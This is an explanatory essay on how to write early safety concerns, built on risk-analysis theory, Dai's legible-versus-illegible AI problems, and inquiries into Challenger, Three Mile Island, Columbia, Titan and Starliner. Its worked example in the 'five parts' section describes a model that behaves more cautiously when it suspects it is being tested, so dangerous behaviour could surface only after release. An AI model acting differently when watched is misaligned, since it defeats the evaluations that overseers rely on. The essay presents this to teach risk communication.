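# How to write a safety concern when the risk is speculative and diffuse

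## What makes an early safety concern hard to state?

A safety concern is a written statement that something may cause harm, made before anyone has established that it does. Engineers write them about components, doctors about medicines, and researchers at AI companies about what a new model can do. The reader is usually an executive, a board or a regulator who can delay a release, pay for more tests or do nothing, and who generally knows less about the technical matter than the writer. If the concern is badly written, the reader may ignore a real danger or spend heavily on one that doesn't exist.

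Concerns about AI are often hard to state well because much of the evidence does not exist yet and some of the harms do not happen at any obvious moment. A few terms from risk analysis help clarify both difficulties.

### Hazard, risk, likelihood and confidence

A hazard is a source of danger, and a risk is the possibility that it does damage. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) give the example of the ocean, which is the same hazard for everyone. Crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, but crossing it on the liner Queen Elizabeth is a small one because the ship is a safeguard. They count awareness as a safeguard too, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner runs less risk than one who doesn't. A written concern is a safeguard in this sense, and it takes little effort to provide.

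"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" defines risk analysis as answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Together, the answers for each scenario form a triplet of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the set of all these triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. Kaplan and Garrick, who wrote the paper, object to the common habit of multiplying probability by damage. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and a certain single death both come to one expected death, but hardly anyone would treat them alike.

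Likelihood, the middle term, is how probable the harm is. People often decline to state one because they have no data, but Kaplan and Garrick think this confuses probability with frequency. A frequency is a count over repeated trials, while a probability is a degree of belief, which has a definite meaning even for an event that can happen only once. For example, someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as sure of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. On this view, people need probabilities precisely when they are short of data.

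A probability alone does not show how much evidence supports it. If two researchers both put the chance of some failure at 10%, one after thousands of test runs and the other after reading a single odd transcript, next week's test could easily move the second researcher's estimate to 1% or 50% but will barely move the first's. Confidence is how well founded a judgment of likelihood is, and how much new evidence could shift it. One of the ways of describing a risk in the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) takes confidence into account. It lists the consequences, a measure of uncertainty about them, and the background knowledge behind both, with a judgment of how strong that knowledge is.

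Background knowledge matters even more because the writer and reader do not share it. Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles where someone put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching in carried no risk, which would have been reasonable given what he knew. A decision maker who has not seen the test results is in much the same position, and can learn very little from a bare verdict such as "this is dangerous".

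### What "speculative" and "diffuse" add

A speculative risk is a possible harm for which there is little or no direct evidence yet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in computer security, while the case for risks from future capabilities relies on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Someone writing about a speculative risk therefore has no frequency to cite, and their confidence will be low however carefully they work.

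It may also mean that the scenario is missing from everyone's list. A critic of a well-known reactor safety study worried about accidents its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick respond by proposing an extra category, "other", with its own probability. They note that one piece of evidence about this category is always available, namely that nothing in it has happened so far. That evidence carries some weight for a type of reactor that has operated for decades, but almost none for a capability that appeared last month.

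A diffuse risk is a possible harm spread over many small effects, with no single event, victim or responsible person. Risks to human autonomy are an example. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, and that a small share of the tens of millions of people who use AI companion apps show patterns of increased loneliness. Such a harm is hard to fit into a triplet because the "scenario" is that things go on as they are, nobody can date the damage, and each instance is small enough that it could have another cause.

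A risk can be speculative without being diffuse, or the reverse. An AI model that helps a novice produce a dangerous pathogen would be a speculative risk but a concentrated one, because it would have an event, victims and a culprit. Loneliness among users of companion apps is diffuse, but researchers can already measure it. A harm that is both speculative and diffuse is the hardest to write about, because the writer has no past event to point to and no future one to describe.

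### The two errors

A decision maker who receives a concern can miss a real danger by failing to act, or respond to a false alarm by acting against a danger that does not exist. Better evidence reduces both errors. Without it, people can only adjust how much suspicion it takes to raise the alarm. Lowering that threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

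Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, shows how large the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms can be. Suppose a test scores every suspicious capability, and the scores of harmless and dangerous capabilities form two bell curves of equal width with centres one standard deviation apart. The evidence is weak because the curves overlap heavily. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the dangerous capabilities also flags about 74% of the harmless ones. Raising the threshold until it flags only 5% of the harmless ones means missing about 74% of the dangerous ones. If the centres were three standard deviations apart, a threshold that caught 95% of the dangerous capabilities would flag only about 9% of the harmless ones.

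The problem is worse when dangerous capabilities are rare. If 50 capabilities in 1,000 are dangerous, the cautious threshold in the weak-evidence case produces about 750 warnings, of which some 48 are right. A researcher who follows that policy faithfully will be wrong in about fifteen of every sixteen warnings, and the people who receive them will notice that most are wrong.

Tornado warnings in the United States show the same trade-off. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) covers 31 years of them. Between 1986 and the early 2000s, the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of before touchdown rose from about a quarter to nearly 70%, while the share of warnings that proved false slowly fell, because forecasting improved. In 2012 the default warning became shorter, and forecasters apparently began to put more weight on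 avoiding false alarms. False alarms fell, but so did the share of tornadoes warned of in advance, from 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2013–16. The drop was largest among weak tornadoes, so safety probably suffered less than these figures suggest. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2025) found that the Weather Service had met its false-alarm goal in nine of twelve years but had consistently fallen short on detection and lead time.

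People who warn about a new AI capability may wait years to learn whether they were right, or never find out, while forecasters learn within the hour. This makes it hard to say where the threshold for a warning should be. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Early action may be ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves societies exposed.

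The burden of proof is the duty to show either that a system is safe or that it is not. When the evidence is too weak to settle the question, the side with this burden tends to lose. The engineers who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 had to show that the launch was unsafe, and they lost the argument.

### Legible and illegible problems

A concern is legible if a decision maker outside the specialty can see what the writer claims, the grounds for the claim, and what follows from it. Wei Dai (2025) applied the word to the problems themselves in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a LessWrong post. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot.

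Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while a problem they understand (a legible problem) appears unsolved, but may well deploy it despite a problem they do not understand. Solving a legible problem therefore removes an obstacle to deployment and brings the date forward, which leaves less time for the illegible problems. As a result, work on legible problems may do little to reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, or may even increase it on balance, much like work that makes AI more capable. Work on illegible problems does not have this drawback, and making one legible is, in Dai's words, "almost as good as solving it", because leaders will then delay deployment on their own.

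If this is right, writing concerns well is one of the most useful things a safety researcher can do. Commenters on the post give several reasons for doubt.

The most damaging objection is that leaders may deploy anyway. One commenter called the premise that they will hold back "the halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to lead to deployment even if researchers had plainly shown a 20% chance that a system had catastrophic unsolved problems. Bengio and colleagues also write that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed before risk management. Dai replied that the argument survives if one replaces "legible problems" with problems that are likely to hold up deployment. But this saves only half of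 the argument, because if incentives rather than understanding decide what holds up a release, making a problem legible is no longer almost as good as solving it.

Companies' actions so far fall somewhere between the two positions. Dai gives help with biological weapons as an example of a legible problem. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers could not rule out from their tests that new models might help novices build such weapons, so they added safeguards but still released the models.

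Other replies concern the value of work on legible problems. In a footnote, Dai restates a counterargument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that solving a legible problem can be a prerequisite for solving a less legible one. Researchers may need the lessons they learn from getting current models to behave in order to do the same with later ones. Dai disputes the details of that dependency and asks whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. A commenter added that the best time to work on a danger is probably when it has become legible, because researchers can then run experiments on it. The commenter also doubted that every legible problem delays a release. On this view, no company would postpone a model because the document that sets out its intended behaviour was mediocre, so someone who improves that document does good without hastening the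 release.

A problem may also be illegible because it isn't real. When readers asked Dai for examples, Dai at first declined because people would dismiss a true example as no real problem, though a list followed in a separate post. The reasoning is fair, but a mistaken researcher could say the same. An obscure danger and a confused idea look alike to a decision maker, so a writer who wants a hearing has to supply something that tells them apart.

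Several commenters observed that legibility also depends on the audience, since one group of specialists may easily see a problem that another misses. One commenter listed four causes of illegibility: the problem may affect only future systems, take a long chain of reasoning to reach, contradict a mistaken assumption about present systems, or be emotionally or politically inconvenient. A writer can do a lot to explain a long chain of reasoning or correct a mistaken assumption, but clearer prose will not make a problem much less inconvenient.

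None of the participants had measured how often a well-understood problem delays a release, so the dispute rests on plausible arguments and a few cases. A writer can most safely assume that most decision makers need a clear statement of the concern before they will act, but that a clear statement is often not enough.

### The five parts of a concern

A decision maker needs five things from a written concern. The example is a tester's worry about a new model.

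1. **What the writer observed.** The model behaves more cautiously in those transcripts where its output mentions that it may be in a test.
2. **What harm might follow, and how.** Dangerous behaviour could stay hidden during testing and appear after release.
3. **How likely that is.** The tester thinks it improbable, though far from negligible.
4. **How well founded the judgment is.** It rests on forty transcripts from one type of test, and nobody has tried to repeat the result.
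5. **What the writer asks for.** Two more weeks of tests that resemble ordinary use, before the release date becomes final.

The harm and its likelihood answer Kaplan and Garrick's three questions, and the judgment of how well founded these claims are corresponds to the background knowledge that Aven and colleagues add. Neither scheme includes the observation or the request, but a concern needs both because one person is passing it to another. A reader who isn't given the observation can judge the concern only by the writer's reputation, and can agree with it but do nothing if it doesn't include a request.

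Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of a safety concern. Accident inquiries show what people observed and asked for before a disaster and who read their warnings, but because inquiries usually follow disasters, they mostly preserve the warnings that were right. Experiments on risk communication test how readers understand a stated likelihood, usually with volunteers who have nothing at stake. Working documents, such as risk registers and the risk reports of AI companies, show how organisations phrase the harm and their own doubts, but rarely whether the phrasing changed a decision. The theory of precaution deals mainly with how much one may reasonably ask of others when the evidence is weak.

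## What did the Challenger engineers write, and why did it fail?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, with seven people aboard. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, had been writing about the fault for months and had argued against the launch the night before. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, questioned nearly everyone involved, and its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reproduces charts, memos and testimony at length.

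### The joint

Each booster was a stack of steel segments that crews joined at the launch site. In each of these "field joints", a primary rubber O-ring and a secondary one as backup had to keep the burning gas inside. At ignition, gas pressure pushed the primary ring into the gap between the segments, sealing it. But the same pressure also bent the metal and widened the gap, as a 1977 test had shown, so the ring had to spring outwards fast enough to keep the gap sealed. If it was too slow, hot gas got past it, which the engineers called blow-by. They could rely on the secondary ring to stop the leak only in the first fraction of a second, before the joint had opened too far.

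Rubber stiffens in the cold. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, told the Commission that using a cold ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In 1985 Thiokol's engineers squeezed a ring between two plates and drew the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered when they stopped the test after ten minutes. In flight, the critical period lasted about 0.6 seconds. The test must have been harsher than a launch in some way, because shuttles had flown safely at 75°F, but it clearly showed that the ring recovered more slowly in the cold.

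### The memos of July 1985

Boisjoly began to suspect the cold after inspecting the boosters from flight 51-C, which flew in January 1985. Their seals had been at about 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature so far. Gas had blown past the primary ring in two field joints and blackened the grease behind it. Boisjoly recalls in *Pre-Disaster Background* that NASA's managers insisted on a softer version of this view for the higher review boards. The final chart still said that low temperature had made such blow-by more likely, but called the condition acceptable. The Rogers Commission found that nobody presented the effect of temperature at the top-level review that February.

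In June, inspectors took apart a different kind of joint, at the nozzle of a booster that had flown in April. The primary ring had never sealed, and the gas had eaten into the secondary ring. On 22 July Boisjoly wrote that Thiokol might lose its contract, or NASA might lose a flight, unless the company found a solution soon. In a second memo, on 31 July, he told Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that it had been a mistake to keep flying "without fear of failure" while engineers studied the problem. If the same thing happened in a field joint, he wrote, the outcome would be "a jump ball" (a toss-up), and failure would cost lives. He asked Lund to give an existing unofficial team the authority to work on the problem full time.

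This is a good memo by most standards, with an observation, a harm, a mechanism and a request. It is weaker on likelihood, because the toss-up applied only if a primary ring in a field joint failed to seal, and Boisjoly did not estimate how likely that was. It also does not mention temperature, although Boisjoly had suspected the cold for six months and had the plate tests to support him. His manager stamped the memo "company private", and few people saw it before the accident.

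Even so, Boisjoly got what he asked for when Lund announced a task force on 20 August. But he had asked for staff without asking anyone to stop flying, and the staff were then slow to get anything done. In October he complained that a purchase request passed through six to eight people before anyone placed the order. Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system and final assembly, opened a report that month with the word "HELP!". He had come to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. When the Commission asked whether Ebeling had told anyone, the answer was "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

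NASA headquarters had received a softer message. On 19 August, managers from Thiokol and from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, briefed headquarters on every known case of damage. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical", but advised that it was safe to continue flying if each joint passed a leak check and met certain other conditions. Someone trying to keep to a launch schedule could take that advice as permission to keep flying.

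### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. Thiokol held a first call with Marshall at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay, but Stanley Reinartz, the manager, thought it had only raised questions that needed looking into.

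The engineers had less than an hour to prepare for the main call, which began at 8:45 p.m. They sent thirteen charts and a title page, some of them handwritten. Boisjoly writes in *Telecon Meeting* that the charts covered past damage to the rings, the timing of the seal, the likely effects of cold, a drawing of the joint, a comparison of blow-by on different flights, the hardness and springiness of the rubber, leak tests with cold gas, how far the rings stayed flattened and how tightly they fitted, and earlier ring temperatures. The last two charts gave conclusions and recommendations. One chart was unchanged from the August briefing, after which NASA had kept flying.

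The chart of O-ring temperatures listed four motors that Thiokol had fired on the ground, at 47 to 52°F, and only two of the 24 earlier flights. The two flights were 51-C at 53°F, with heavy blow-by, and 61-A at 75°F, with light blow-by. The forecast for Challenger was 27 to 29°F. Lund concluded that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

The charts contained evidence that an opponent could use. Motors fired on the ground at temperatures below 53°F had shown no blow-by. The engineers noted that these motors were a poor guide to a real flight because workers had repaired the protective putty in the joints by hand before firing. Cold-gas tests had shown no leak at 30°F, but they used a solid metal block whose gap could not open. The engineers also conceded in their conclusions that temperature was not the only factor in blow-by, and someone on the line pointed out that it had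 happened at 75°F. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify the concern, he could not, and said only that the cold was "away from goodness" in the existing data. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, later told the Commission that the data were "not totally conclusive" but showed "things going in the wrong direction".

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, objected that the evidence did not change the reasoning NASA had relied on for earlier flights. The launch rules set a minimum air temperature of 31°F but no minimum temperature for the joint. Thiokol was therefore proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the old ones, and Mulloy said that under such a rule NASA might not be able to launch until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not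 launch against the contractor's advice. The launch would therefore not go ahead unless Thiokol changed its recommendation.

Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the boosters, asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly's colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease, but both stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers.

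Kilminster read out Thiokol's new position. He said the rings would be 20°F colder than on 51-C, so they would be harder and take longer to seat, and more gas might get past them. But he said the temperature data were inconclusive, the ring could lose three times as much material as it had on 51-C and still seal, and the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke.

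### A demand for the wrong proof

Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening Thiokol's managers looked for a way to show that the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said, and added that they should have noticed the switch. Boisjoly and another engineer had the same impression, but Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before other flights. The standard of proof changed, apparently without anyone announcing it, as NASA's managers challenged each piece of evidence and Thiokol answered the challenges one at a time without asking what evidence showed that a launch at 29°F was safe.

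No honest engineer could have met the reversed standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that five of the six field joints on Challenger did not fail. The engineers could not have proved that cold joints always fail, because that isn't true. They could show at most that the risk was higher and that nobody knew by how much.

A lower temperature limit might have served the engineers better. McDonald could see why NASA disputed 53°F, since motors had worked below it. But he did not understand how anyone could accept a launch below 40°F, which he believed was the lowest temperature for which NASA had qualified the motor. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the propellant's average temperature. McDonald thought this absurd, because such a large mass of fuel would stay warm through hours of extreme cold. A recommendation based on 40°F would also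 have ruled out the launch, and NASA would have had to defend an exception to an existing limit instead of Thiokol having to defend a new one.

The officials with the final say never heard Thiokol's objections. Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, at about 11:30 p.m. to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings, which he regarded as a matter settled at a lower level. The launch director, the head of the Kennedy Space Center and NASA's head of space flight did not know of the objections either. The launch director later testified that the launch would not have gone ahead below 53°F if they had known. Hindsight may have influenced that testimony, but these officials had not taken a position the night before that they needed to defend.

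Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, also warned NASA that morning about ice on the launch pad. Its division president wanted NASA to understand that launching was not safe. At the meeting, a Rockwell vice president said the company could not assure that it was safe to fly, and NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not take this as a recommendation against launching. The Rogers Commission also found Rockwell's statement ambiguous, though it criticised NASA for seeming to ask for proof of danger here too. The ice did not cause the accident. Rockwell's warning did not make clear what NASA should do, whereas Thiokol's engineers had named a temperature and said not to launch below it.

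### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

In *Visual Explanations*, Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, puts much of the blame on the engineers' charts. None of the thirteen plotted damage against temperature. They left out the temperatures of 22 of the 24 flights, including 17 on which the rings had not eroded, and without undamaged flights nobody can tell whether damage is more common in the cold. The engineers also chose blow-by as their measure, which invited the comparison between the flights at 53°F and 75°F. Tufte writes that with the right graph, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

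The Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation*, a lecture that Boisjoly later helped expand, replies in the engineers' defense that they did not have the temperatures. Thiokol had calculated ring temperatures for only two flights, and Boisjoly had requested launch temperatures and other data the previous September but received none. Tufte's graph also mixes ring temperatures for those two flights with air temperatures for others. The two can differ considerably. When 51-C flew, the air was at 64°F and the rings were at 53°F.

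Their other objection is that Tufte scored damage of every kind, with erosion prominent, while the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. Blow-by was the sign of that. On 51-C the soot was jet black and covered arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around two joints, while on 61-A it was light grey and covered 30 to 40 degrees. The engineers argued that NASA should not fly far outside its experience with a seal that nobody fully understood. They did not claim to have found a statistical trend.

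The defenders are right that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's graph that evening, so the charge of incompetence fails. They are also right about blow-by, but a graph of it might not have persuaded anyone. The Commission's table lists only two flights on which gas blew past a field-joint ring, the same two that the engineers showed. A plot of blow-by would have had one high point at 53°F, one low point at 75°F and zeros everywhere else, including at 57, 58 and 63°F.

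Tufte's point about undamaged flights still holds. The Rogers Commission made the same point, but in criticizing the managers, who had looked only at flights with damage and seen no pattern. The Commission counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above. One of those twenty should be excluded because its boosters sank and nobody could inspect them, which leaves damage on three of 19.

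| Joint temperature at launch | Flights inspected | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250. That makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is, because the cutoff between cold and warm flights was drawn from the same data. The Commission labels all these temperatures as joint temperatures, so if the defenders are right about the air temperatures, some of the flights may belong in a colder row.

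Statisticians can go further with logistic regression, a model in which the log-odds of an event change in a straight line with some quantity. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley applied it to the shuttle flights in 1989. A simple version fitted to the 23 flights in the Commission's table gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = 14.44 − 0.224T,

where p is the probability of damage to at least one field joint and T is the temperature in °F. At 60°F the model puts that probability at about 73%, and at 31°F, the joint temperature that the Commission lists for Challenger, at more than 99.9%.

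The second figure is much less certain than it looks. The coldest earlier flight was at 53°F, so the model extrapolates 22 degrees below data that span only 28 degrees. A rough 95% interval for the probability at 31°F runs from a little under one half to almost one. The plate tests are a better reason than the regression to believe that the trend continued below 53°F, because they show why it should.

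Damage is also not the same as disaster, since all seven damaged flights returned safely. To estimate the chance of losing a shuttle, an analyst must also judge how often gas would get through the primary ring and how often the secondary would then fail, and the flights provided very little evidence on either. If Boisjoly had presented the table and the regression that night, Mulloy could still have replied that damaged rings had always held. Boisjoly could have used the table to answer a narrower objection, that the blow-by at 75°F showed that temperature was irrelevant.

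### How damage became acceptable

That reply would have been persuasive because NASA and Thiokol had accepted damaged rings for years. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. People see a departure from what they expected, find a technical reason to accept it, and then judge the next departure against this new normal. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or hiding anything. Engineers who worry about the problem can also take part, and Boisjoly told the Commission that one of the charts shown on 27 January gave the rationale for continuing to fly.

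The designers had expected no gas to touch the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. Engineers later calculated that such erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and they found in the laboratory that a ring would still seal after losing 0.095 inches. NASA took this margin of about 5% as grounds for flying. The nozzle ring that prompted Boisjoly's memo had lost 0.171 inches. In July 1985, Mulloy responded by formally constraining launches, but he then waived the constraint for each of the six flights before the Challenger accident.

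Each acceptance also made the next warning harder to write. An engineer who objected in January 1986 had to explain why a condition that Thiokol had called "not desirable but is acceptable" in February 1985 was no longer acceptable. Flights had continued since then despite the plate tests and the failed nozzle seal. The paperwork also made the problem look smaller. In December 1985, at Marshall's request, Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although its task force was still looking for a fix. Mulloy testified that Marshall had rejected the proposal. But the constraint did not come up at Challenger's readiness review on 15 January, and eight days later someone mistakenly marked the problem as closed.

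## Why do clear warnings still fail to move decision makers?

The Thiokol engineers had only a few hours and little data, but other people have given plain warnings in good time, with better evidence, and still failed to change the decision. Inquiries into a reactor accident, the loss of a second shuttle, a lost submersible and a troubled test flight show where a warning can fail after it is written. Experiments have tested some of the same mechanisms.

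### Three Mile Island: a memo that nobody had to answer

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Emergency pumps started and injected more. The operators judged the amount of water in the cooling system by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to it. That level was high, so they shut the pumps off. But water elsewhere in the system had begun to boil, and the steam was pushing water up into the tank, which kept the level high while the system drained.

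Bert Dunn ran the group that analysed emergency cooling at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, Dunn (1978) warned the company's licensing manager that other operators might repeat the mistake made at Toledo, where operators had left the emergency cooling pumps off for 20 to 30 minutes. He explained why the pumps must run until they can make up for the reactor's heat, and why nobody can set that time in advance. Dunn thought it fortunate that the reactor there was at very low power with almost fresh fuel. At full power, he wrote, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. He recommended a rule for when operators could stop the pumps, and called the matter very serious.

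The memo has an observation, a mechanism, a harm, a rough likelihood and a request, but the request is weak. Dunn recommended "that operating procedures be written" without saying who should write them or by when. He addressed the memo to the licensing department, which dealt with the regulator, and sent copies to ten other people. The rule was also hard for an outsider to follow. Its two conditions were alternatives, but a reader could see this only by knowing that the low-pressure pumps in one cannot work at the normal operating pressure in the other.

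The department that advised operating plants then objected that if the pumps kept running, they might fill the pressurizer completely and force water through pipes and valves meant for steam. In August 1978 one of its managers, Donald Hallman, asked Bruce Karrasch, who headed another department and was on Dunn's copy list, to settle the matter. Hallman opens his memo with a proposed change of "philosophy" and two questions about surges of water, and mentions the danger to the core only near the end. He received no written answer before the accident, and the plants heard nothing about the problem.

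On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The water level in the pressurizer rose, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps, and about half the core melted. That October, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that Dunn's warning "fell between the cracks" and could have prevented the accident if the company had heeded it. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power utility, had sent a similar concern in April 1978 to Babcock & Wilcox, which took nine months to respond and never told its other customers.

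A better memo might have made someone responsible for answering it, but the answer would still have had to reach the operators in the control room. At Three Mile Island, according to the Commission, analysts without a nuclear background screened reports of experience at other plants. The reports sometimes took months to reach the right person, and the training department held one two-hour class a year on them.

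### Columbia: a request for pictures and a reassuring title

About 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard. The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* came out that August.

Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. The Board counted three requests for pictures of the wing from outside agencies, such as the military, that had suitable telescopes and satellites. All three failed. On 22 January, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, tried to find out who had made one of the requests and whether there was a "mandatory" need for it. She found neither a source nor a mandatory need, and had the request cancelled. According to the Board, she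 did not ask the engineers who were assessing the damage.

Those engineers wanted pictures because they did not know how bad the damage was, but managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would order pictures. As with Challenger, the people who were worried had to prove the danger. Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, also hurt their case by sending his request through the engineering department instead of the flight's chain of command. The Board thought this made managers see the request as a matter of engineering interest with no bearing on the mission. After the refusal, Rocha drafted an email calling it "bordering on irresponsible". He showed the draft to a colleague but never sent it.

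Rocha bluntly asked whether NASA could "beg" for outside help, but he could have explained more fully what the pictures were for. Managers believed that nobody could repair a damaged wing in orbit, in which case a picture would change nothing. The Board later examined a rescue by Atlantis, the next shuttle in line, and judged it risky but feasible if NASA had recognised the damage early enough. If Rocha had named the decisions the pictures could affect, managers would have had more to weigh than the engineers' curiosity.

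Boeing's engineers estimated the damage with a model based on earlier tests. One of their slides was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". This was reassuring, because it meant the model had tended to predict more damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles than tests produced. Near the bottom of the slide, in smaller type, they wrote that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database". The foam had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, compared with about 3 for the test pieces.

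The difference was a factor of 640, so the tests could not support the slide's title. Edward Tufte, whose analysis the Board printed, also noted that the slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times, in senses ranging from a noticeable effect to damage that could destroy the shuttle. A title such as "The foam was 640 times larger than anything we have tested" would have used the same data and given a hurried reader the opposite impression. The managers who met on 24 January instead heard a short spoken summary that left out most of the doubts.

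The slide was badly written, but its readers also already expected good news. Foam had come off the tank on most earlier flights for which NASA had pictures. In October 2002 a piece from the same part of the tank had struck one of the boosters, and NASA flew again without fixing the problem.

### Titan: a reader who understood and disagreed

OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. The submersible imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) announced an inquiry report with 17 safety recommendations.

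David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, had inspected Titan in January 2018. In his report, he described visible porosity and separating layers in a sample of the hull material, and complained that nobody had scanned the hull itself for flaws. He wrote that managers had dismissed his spoken concerns several times, so he was now creating an official record. He asked that nobody dive in Titan until the company had finished correcting the faults. His request was better than Dunn's because he specified what must not happen in the meantime.

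Rush and other managers met Lochridge the next day. According to his later court filing, he learned there that the viewport's maker would certify it only to 1,300 metres, although OceanGate planned to take passengers to 4,000. The company then dismissed him. He complained to the federal workplace-safety agency under a whistleblower-protection law that the Coast Guard later called ineffective. OceanGate sued him, and the two sides settled.

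Outsiders also failed to persuade Rush. In March 2018, more than three dozen people, many of them submersible experts, signed a Marine Technology Society letter urging him to have an independent body review the design. The U.S. Coast Guard lists the letter as evidence on its *Titan Submersible* page. The inquiry singled out Rush as a major reason for the disaster (Deliso, 2025, *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*). Former employees testified that OceanGate routinely put profit before safety and silenced its critics (Michigan Public, 2025).

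Probably no wording would have persuaded Rush. He understood the objection and disagreed with it, he led the company, and no outside body had to approve the design. Lochridge's report was still worth writing because it gave investigators a dated account of what OceanGate knew. But to prevent the dives, it would have had to reach someone who could overrule Rush.

### Starliner: dissent that arrived late and still counted

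Boeing's Starliner capsule took off on 5 June 2024 with two astronauts bound for the International Space Station. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward to dock. The crew and controllers recovered four of them. NASA and Boeing then argued for weeks about whether the astronauts should come home in Starliner.

NASA released its investigation report on 19 February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes at length from the organisational chapters, which draw on 66 interviews. Tests before the first uncrewed flight, in 2019, had shown that heat might push the thrusters beyond their limits, and thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. The report found that NASA still accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", and so misrepresented how severe the heat problem was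 and what it could do in flight. NASA's written decision on the thrusters therefore understated the risk it was taking.

While Starliner was in orbit, the leaders of Boeing's team and of NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which had bought the flight, kept signalling that they were ready to bring the crew back in it. According to NASA's report, as reprinted in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026), other NASA teams believed that those leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone, and some people stopped objecting. One interviewee recalled colleagues saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." Another compared opposing the leaders to "pushing a rock uphill". Some interviewees suggested that several leaders had kept a habit from the shuttle years, when crews usually had to accept the risk of return because they had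 no other way home. The Starliner crew, however, could wait on the station for another vehicle.

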